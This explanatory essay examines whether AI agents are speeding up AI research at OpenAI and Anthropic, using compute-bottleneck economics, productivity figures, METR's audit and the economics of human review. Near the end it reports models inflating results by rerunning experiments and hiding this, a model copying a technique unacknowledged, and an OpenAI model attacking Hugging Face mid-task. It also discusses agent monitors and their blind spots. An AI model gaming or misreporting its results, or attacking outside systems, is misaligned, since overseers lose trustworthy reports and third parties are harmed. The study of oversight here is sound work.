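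More compute has the opposite effect. If compute rises tenfold and labour stays at 1, an additional researcher becomes 3.5 times as valuable if compute and labour are complements, and about twice as valuable if they are substitutes. Anthropic's large chip orders are therefore, on their own, a reason to hire researchers. The threat to researchers' jobs comes from AI agents that do the same work, and it is greatest when chips are scarce.

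All of this assumes that agents' work and people's work are interchangeable once they are measured in the same units. If people supply something the agents cannot, such as sound judgement about which results to believe, they are a third input alongside agent labour and compute. Cheap agent labour could then make people more valuable, even with compute fixed.

### Four laboratories and two answers

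Economists have estimated r for factories many times, but hardly ever for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that companies try to keep costs down. Computation became much cheaper over the decade, while researchers did not. If compute can easily replace people, companies should have used far more compute per employee, but if the two have to be used together, that ratio should have changed very little.

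Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they count raw compute, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. At that elasticity, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

But researchers may need to run experiments on models close in size to the company's largest, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

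The data on this question are thin. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff. They filled gaps in the wage data using job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and had to guess which chips some companies were using.

The one-third assumption weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and researchers can't estimate much about how companies use an input that is constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

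Adjusting for the size of the largest models changed the first estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. If raw compute were the right thing to count, the adjustment should not have changed the result. This is a good reason to distrust 2.58, but it doesn't show that −0.10 is correct.

Both estimates also describe people and chips in a period when AI did little of the research, and they treat all labour as equally good and equally fast. They are therefore of little use to a company choosing between another hundred agents and another thousand chips in 2026.

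### Will compute set the pace?

This elasticity partly determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is plausible if labour and compute are substitutes. If they are complements, the growing number of AI researchers cannot run enough experiments, and the acceleration dies out. The exception is when each discovery makes the next one easier to find, but then human researchers alone would have been enough to set off an explosion.

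Epoch AI has argued that compute could well stop such an explosion early. Its example is an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity of that strength would end the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning with r = −0.4, the case worked above, where research can never go more than about six times as fast. (An elasticity of exactly 0.7 gives r = −0.43 and a limit nearer five.)

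The limit is very sensitive to r. With equal weights, it is 2 at r = −1, 4 at r = −0.5, 32 at r = −0.2 and 1,024 at r = −0.1. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of r for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum acceleration anywhere from less than twofold to about a hundredfold.

Forethought doubts that any of those estimates apply to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. As the table shows, one can learn almost nothing from a doubling about which column a company is in.

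Substitution may also get easier with time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but in a few years it can reorganise or build different machines. Longer-run estimates of r tend to be closer to zero, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this kind of reorganisation is the reason. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days. That may be possible, but they would still have to wait for experiments to show whether the new arrangement was better.

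The estimates also count workers without adjusting for their skill. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast, which exceeds the 5.7 limit even without new chips or superhuman researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but accepting r = −0.4 means concluding that these researchers badly misjudge their own field.

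Forethought also argues that researchers with unlimited thinking time and the same machines could stop failing runs sooner, design more informative experiments, extrapolate from smaller ones and tune every layer of the software. It therefore concludes that a limit below 10 is implausible and that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The list is sensible, but Forethought doesn't measure the combined effect, so a sceptic could accept every item and still think the total gain is fivefold.

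Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Forethought therefore does not confidently reject the bottleneck, and it says it is unsure whether it disagrees with Epoch AI's overall conclusion.

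### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The best objection to the idea that compute bottlenecks research is that a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles too, however poorly one input replaces the other.

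Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, if AI does all the research and the company's physical compute stays constant, the first doubling of software efficiency might take 12 months. Each further doubling might require 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If monthly research effort doubles each time, the second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the times keep shrinking. Mathematically, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, but the algorithms would run into the physical limits of the chips long before that.

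Now suppose that better software multiplies the AI researchers but not the experiments, and take r = −0.4 again. The second doubling takes 13 months, the third 15 and the fourth 18. Progress slows because the researchers can't run enough experiments to test their ideas, although the difficulty of ideas hasn't changed.

Progress can slow even when both inputs double. If each doubling needs 2.5 times the effort of the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. Predicting an explosion therefore requires knowing both whether software makes experiments cheaper and how fast ideas are getting harder to find in AI. Economists have had trouble measuring that rate even in older fields.

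Better algorithms may not make up for limited compute when experiments have to be run near the frontier scale. If researchers must test ideas at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms do not let them run more tests. They make the test and the full run more productive by the same amount, so the company can still afford only a hundred tests for the price of one full run. A company could get around this by keeping its largest model the same size for a while, but its rivals might keep building larger ones.

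Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is the strongest evidence against the bottleneck, and the fall in experiments also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number stayed constant within each company. The continued progress shows that researchers have so far learned from relatively smaller tests, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep doing so with a thousand times as many ideas to check.

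### Amdahl's law and the working week

Labour has its own bottlenecks. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 50-hour week writing and fixing code, and 20 hours reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes 3 hours, and the whole week's work takes 23 hours instead of 50. The researcher is then about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other tasks would still take 20 hours, so the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times.

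By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/[(1 − p) + p/s] times as fast. Here p is 0.6 and s is 10, so the whole becomes 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as fast.

Amdahl's law is the earlier production function with r = −1 and an elasticity of 0.5, so it is more pessimistic than the manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI used. It assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but sensible people would adjust. A researcher whose coding now takes almost no time might build all five candidate designs instead of debating which is best. That replaces some deciding with coding, and the gain can exceed 2.5. Testing all five designs also takes five times as much compute, which makes compute a bottleneck again.

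### Turning faster labour into faster progress

A 2026 dispute over Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had not been released to the public, showed how much depends on these assumptions. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. It estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

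*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes both numbers. A fourfold productivity gain could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. It could also mean that the tasks people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because people take on extra low-value tasks when AI makes them quick to do. Having AI do 90% of the work is also worth far less than a tenfold speedup. Redwood Research guessed that the real multiplier, in the first sense, was about 1.55.

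Redwood Research models the speed of research as labour speed to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. If labour is four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But research accounts for only about two-thirds of AI progress in this model. The other third comes from using more compute for training, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress is therefore two-thirds of 2.15 plus one-third, or about 1.75 times the old rate.

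Overall progress doubles when research goes 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour speedup of about 5.3 times. By the same formula, speeding up labour 40 times would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

Redwood Research says its exponent of 0.55 is uncertain and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an exponent of 0.7, a labour speedup of 3.7 would double progress. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling progress would take a labour speedup of 21, which is about half of Anthropic's figure and four times Redwood Research's own. Research's two-thirds share of progress is also an estimate. If that share were 85% and the exponent were 0.55, a labour speedup of about 4.1 would be enough.

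The formula is also Cobb-Douglas, so it has no upper limit. If the weight stays at 0.55 but labour and compute are complements, with r at about −0.8, a fortyfold labour speedup doubles overall progress. That value of r is within the range economists find elsewhere in the economy. Anthropic's estimate may therefore reflect a belief in a severe compute bottleneck, although Redwood Research suggests a more mundane explanation, that the survey mostly captured employees' impressions and its "fourfold" was never meant as an exact multiplier.

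Redwood Research has the stronger argument about disclosure, because Anthropic published almost nothing about what the survey asked, and readers can't check the conversion without that information. The evidence is too weak to rule out either side's number for the conversion, so 5.3 is not a known threshold.

A large gain at one task leads to a much smaller gain in the final product. The researcher whose coding became ten times as fast was 2.2 times as fast overall. Under Redwood Research's formula, a laboratory full of such researchers would do research about 1.5 times as fast, and its AI would improve about 1.35 times as fast. That would still be worth billions to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

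The conversion between labour speedup and overall progress has since gained some legal significance. When Redwood Research wrote, Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was a doubling of overall progress. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Anthropic warned investors it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If the threshold is still a doubling, meeting it would imply a labour speedup of about 5 times on Redwood Research's central formula and about 40 times on Anthropic's earlier estimate.

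## What do people still do inside the leading laboratories?

Anthropic and Redwood Research both begin their conversions with a labour speedup, but nobody has measured one directly. To measure one, a laboratory would have to take AI away from a random half of its researchers for several months, and the lost progress would probably outweigh the value of the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published figures that are easy to collect, such as agents' running time, lines of code and employees' own estimates.

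### Hours, dollars and lines of code

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, including those that other agents launch. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

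Running time is a poor guide to output. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fix a bug. If the agent starts four helpers and all five search for an hour and find nothing, that adds five agent-hours. A better agent that fixed the bug alone in ten minutes would add a sixth of an hour. The ratio could therefore fall as agents improve.

The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the top tenth, well above the $1 million that a researcher cost in the earlier examples. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure, so the people who run experiments may use more than the median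 suggests.

Anthropic's count of agents is larger and even harder to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If they ran day and night, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, or 17 for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. That is about five times OpenAI's ratio, but the two ratios are not a reliable comparison of how much each company gets out of its agents, because OpenAI's covers only research staff and the companies may not mean the same thing by a running agent.

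OpenAI also uses its ratio in its marketing. *The work now within reach* repeats the 3.1 figure when it argues that businesses will buy more work as better models make it affordable. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it gives the company a reason to prefer measures that go up.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. One employee reported writing no code for about five months. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

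Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered the case in which every line is as good, and as wordy, as a line from before 2025. In that case, the figure implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under all the standard economic models Kwa used.

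The estimated gain in output depends heavily on the assumptions. A simple version of the calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, gives coding a weight of 0.4 and holds a researcher's other work constant. Eight times as much code then makes total output about 2.3 times as large (8^0.4). If half the lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output is only about 1.7 times as large. With a weight of 0.2 and no padding, it is about 1.5 times as large. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and Kwa says Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

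Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had evidently not thought the job worth four years of an engineer's pay, so the fixes were worth less to the company than that estimate suggests.

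Employees' own estimates are meant to take all this into account. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which partly addresses Redwood Research's complaint about low-value extra tasks. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

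People who use a tool all day find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of a February risk report from Anthropic, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used an AI model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

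### Where people step in

OpenAI has also tried to measure how often agents need help. It had an AI classifier sort researchers' requests by how long they would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

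This fits OpenAI's September announcement that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with hardly any explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed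 a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the same work would have taken a person two or three days.

The two companies' figures are compatible because OpenAI sorted tasks by length and Anthropic sorted them by how open-ended they were, and an open-ended question can take only twenty minutes. AI systems did the grading at both companies, and at Anthropic, Claude graded Claude's work. OpenAI reasonably excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, but a researcher's judgement probably matters most in those tasks.

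A count of interventions also doesn't show how many corrected an agent's mistake and how many only changed the plan. A researcher who tells an agent to use the smaller dataset because the large one is busy has intervened, although the agent has done nothing wrong. If most interventions are like that, better agents won't eliminate them, but if most correct mistakes, people could become unnecessary for these tasks fairly soon.

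OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced into the phases on Epoch AI's list. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. That small share is weaker evidence than it appears that people do the planning. A decision to scale up one training method and drop another fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it. OpenAI also says directly that people set its research priorities, which is better evidence.

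People do seem to be losing the job of helping colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. An Anthropic employee described the same change with some regret, because small favours had kept colleagues aware of each other in a way that asking Claude does not.

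For its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to rate all of its research and development on a scale from AL0 to AL5, using Slack messages and other work records. Mint reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. None was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where a person directs the agent closely and assembles the pieces.

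So people at Anthropic last summer typically directed AI closely. The index is a prototype, though, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Written records are also biased toward agents' work, because an agent leaves a log of everything it does, while two researchers who drop a project over lunch may leave no record.

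Anthropic's compute figures weakly suggest that people have handed AI a larger share of safety research than of other research. In one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for all AI research and development, but about 12% of the compute for the part that AI drove. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work because some of that work relies more on human expertise.

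### Can agents choose what to do next?

Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

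Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before returning to a useful one. It then showed several models the work up to that point and asked each to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

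Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because it chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. A model exactly as good as the researcher would be expected to win more than half of them, so 51% may well mean that Opus 4.5 had worse judgment overall. The test also doesn't measure what a model would do when the researcher was right. If a researcher made 100 such choices and 10 were mistakes, a model that improved 6 of the mistakes but worsened 15 of the 90 good choices would do well on Anthropic's test and still set the project back.

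The improvement over time is more informative because every model was given the same test. With 129 cases, chance could shift either percentage by about eight points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, a supervision method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 50%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%.

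The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Two researchers at $500 an hour would cost $40,000 for a 40-hour week, so the agents were probably cheaper as well as better. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A research team would want to know about the poor transfer before spending more on the method, and the score did not show it.

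InnovationEval reported weaker results for AI. Owen and Bye gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time each and no internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing human technique. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it seemed to copy older methods and made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's rules.

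Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores, and their reasoning shows they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing some of these runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If luck typically moves a score by one point in either direction, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result, and argue that this checking undercuts the value of using AI for research.

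Newer models also failed to match the human technique, even though they had probably read about it in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly copying the technique without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad experiments. One Anthropic employee says that people currently have the ideas and models carry them out ten times faster. That doesn't fit these failures, because the models had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had.

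I would not conclude much from a single technique, especially when the human work in the comparison is a published success. Many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours also fail. Even so, the two experiments are compatible, because agents can beat two people who have a week and a clear scoring rule, yet fall far short of the best work a field produces in a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

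The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. Anthropic gave METR from mid-August to late October to find out how much the company's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. According to the passages Zvi quotes, the material METR could see included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests.

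METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it used to rise ten points a year, it now rises about nineteen. The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

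METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may have sped up less, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

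The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. Allowing for this, Ord gets a speedup of about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection but reports two replies. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost always got a speedup of about two. It also had other evidence, now redacted, that made it take the result more seriously.

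METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Part of the evidence is that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

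If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. Under Redwood Research's central formula, a multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour speedup of about 3.5.

Anthropic's staff report much more than that. The Indian Express reports that those who use the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If labour were 12 times as fast, Anthropic would, by the same formula, be progressing almost three times as fast as before, which is at the top of METR's range. Some of the gap may be because the newest model has not had long to affect the index. The rest probably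 comes from staff overestimating their productivity or counting work that mattered less.

Despite this speed, METR heard that AI helps mainly by assisting people and less by contributing on its own. METR also saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A laboratory can therefore double its pace while people remain involved in nearly all of its important work.

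METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as new information came in. Outsiders can't examine its reasoning. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything, and Anthropic removed from the roughly 100-page report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose how much access it had and whether its findings relied on redacted material. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up.

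The benchmark result is therefore fairly solid for well-specified tasks, while the 80% share is an expert opinion that readers have to take on trust. METR does have a record of disagreeing with its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. That report put the speedup at less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's threshold is two. Rodriguez adds that the company's latest share-sale filing puts it past that threshold, a stronger claim than its earlier warning that it might soon reach it.

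### Better judgement or company rules?

None of these figures shows who made which decision. *Atria Dawn* (2026) comes closer, drawing on agents' logs and 769 task records from the project that built Atria Dawn Preview, a model for research and engineering. The records cover 56 participants and separate proposing a method from selecting one, and diagnosing a problem from fixing it. The project was much smaller than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic, and it started from an existing model with 744 billion parameters.

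Agents often proposed the methods and made the revisions, while people still made most of the final decisions. Participants rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. They were describing their own work on a product they were building, so they probably overstated how much it helped.

*Atria Dawn* gives a good economic reason for people to select which ideas to test. Experienced researchers can rule out bad ideas before anyone pays to try them. If agents propose 100 ideas and each costs $10,000 to test, testing them all costs $1 million. A researcher who can discard 80 in an afternoon without losing the good ones saves $800,000 in testing. Agents may be poor at this partly because they share the same assumptions, so a hundred of them can all miss the same problem.

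Human judgement about which experiments to run is worth less when the experiments are quick and need little compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had come entirely from giving Claude ten ideas to see which worked. A laboratory with plenty of compute can do that with small experiments, but not with a training run that occupies thousands of machines for weeks. People will therefore probably keep choosing the large experiments for longer than the small ones.

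The evidence that people are better than AI is strongest for inventing techniques and for judging whether a result is real. InnovationEval tested invention directly, and the inflated write-ups it found are a good reason not to let an agent judge its own results. Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals. That is plausible, but its test of 129 moments covered the choice of the next step in a session, which is a much smaller decision than what a team should work on next quarter.

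At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. None of these studies tested whether a model would make those decisions better. Even if a model had a better record, the company would have reasons to keep the decisions with people, since its managers have to answer for the outcome. Progress in AI research ability alone would not move these decisions to agents.

Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code is now about as good as their own, and an automated reviewer reads each proposed change, yet engineers still direct and review much of what Claude writes. They may be catching errors that Claude would miss, or following a rule that made sense a year ago. It is also unclear whether AL4 work rose from under 1% to 26% because Claude became more capable or because its supervisors gave it more freedom. Chan and colleagues warn that existing data, mostly benchmarks,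 may not show how far automation has gone in practice or whether oversight is keeping up. To find out whether the engineers' reviews are still worth their time, a company would need to know how many serious errors the reviews catch and what each error would have cost.

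## When does it pay to have a person check the work?

A review pays for itself when the errors it catches would have cost more than the reviewer's time. In symbols, it pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one, L is the loss the company avoids when the reviewer catches it, and c is the cost of the review. If an engineer costs $500 an hour and spends six minutes reviewing a code change, c is $50.

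Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, and a bad change would waste $2,000 of computing time. If the agent gets 5% of its changes wrong, each review saves $80 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000). If the error rate falls to 1%, a review saves only $16, and the company should stop paying for it. But if a mistake would cost $1 million, perhaps by ruining a long training run, a review saves $80 on average even when the agent makes only one error in 10,000 changes.

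Rearranging the rule shows that a check is worth its cost when an error would lose at least c/(p × d). The table applies this threshold to a company whose agents make 1,000 changes a day. An error would cost $500 in 900 of those changes, $20,000 in 90, and $1 million in the other 10.

| Agent's error rate | Review pays if an error would cost more than | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
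| 20% | $313 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $1,250 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.5% | $12,500 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $62,500 | 10 | $500 |
| 0.005% | $1.25 million | 0 | $0 |

The company stops reviewing routine changes early, when the agent still gets one in twenty wrong. It keeps reviewing the ten riskiest until the agent makes fewer than one error in 16,000. But better agents also tend to do more work. If the company's output rises tenfold by the time the error rate reaches 0.1%, people are back to reviewing 100 changes a day, even though 99% of the work goes through unread.

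Error rates in AI research are still well above the lowest in the table. OpenAI estimated in November that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching runs, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. If every failure were a hidden error, a $50 review would be worthwhile for monitoring tasks with more than about $300 at stake and for serving code with more than $83 at stake. However, many failures are obvious without a reviewer, such as a program that won't start, and the p in the rule covers only work that looks finished and is wrong. At OpenAI, apparently completed assignments can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

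Like the company's other spending decisions, the rule leaves out harm to outsiders, so it can recommend dropping a review that protects them.

### Finding the few cases worth reading

Errors are rarely spread evenly, so a company can save a lot by reviewing only the work most likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 changes contain ten errors that would cost $2,000 each, and a reviewer charges $50 per change and catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing everything costs $50,000 and saves $16,000. If a cheap automatic screen picks out 100 suspicious changes that contain eight of the ten errors, reviewing only those costs $5,000 and saves $12,800. Review then pays for itself because the screen has raised the error rate among the changes reviewed from 1% to 8%.

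Anthropic uses automated systems to check its agents' actions, and people review a small number of cases. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system reads records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

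At six minutes each, a billion decisions would take 100 million hours to make by hand, or a month's work for about 600,000 people. If an expert charges $500 an hour and each case takes an hour, the 50 weekly cases cost $25,000. At the same rate and speed, having experts read all 100,000 flagged transcripts would cost $50 million a week.

Applying the rule requires only the product of p and d, which here is the share of actions that the monitor rightly blocks. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per action, a month of screening costs about $1 million. If every block was justified, screening pays as long as the average blocked action would have done more than $47 of damage. That seems likely when agents can alter training runs, although some blocks were presumably false alarms.

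Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its oversight figures as a guide to how well the company oversees its agents. The counts of blocked and escalated cases are better evidence of how much effort goes into oversight than of how well it works, because they don't show how many harmful actions got through. The block rate would be low if the agents behaved well, but also if the monitor missed most of the harmful actions.

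Similarly, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over about five months and sent only about 1,000 to people, many of them deliberate tests. The monitor also did better than relying on employees to report problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes classifiers that pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, with a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes.

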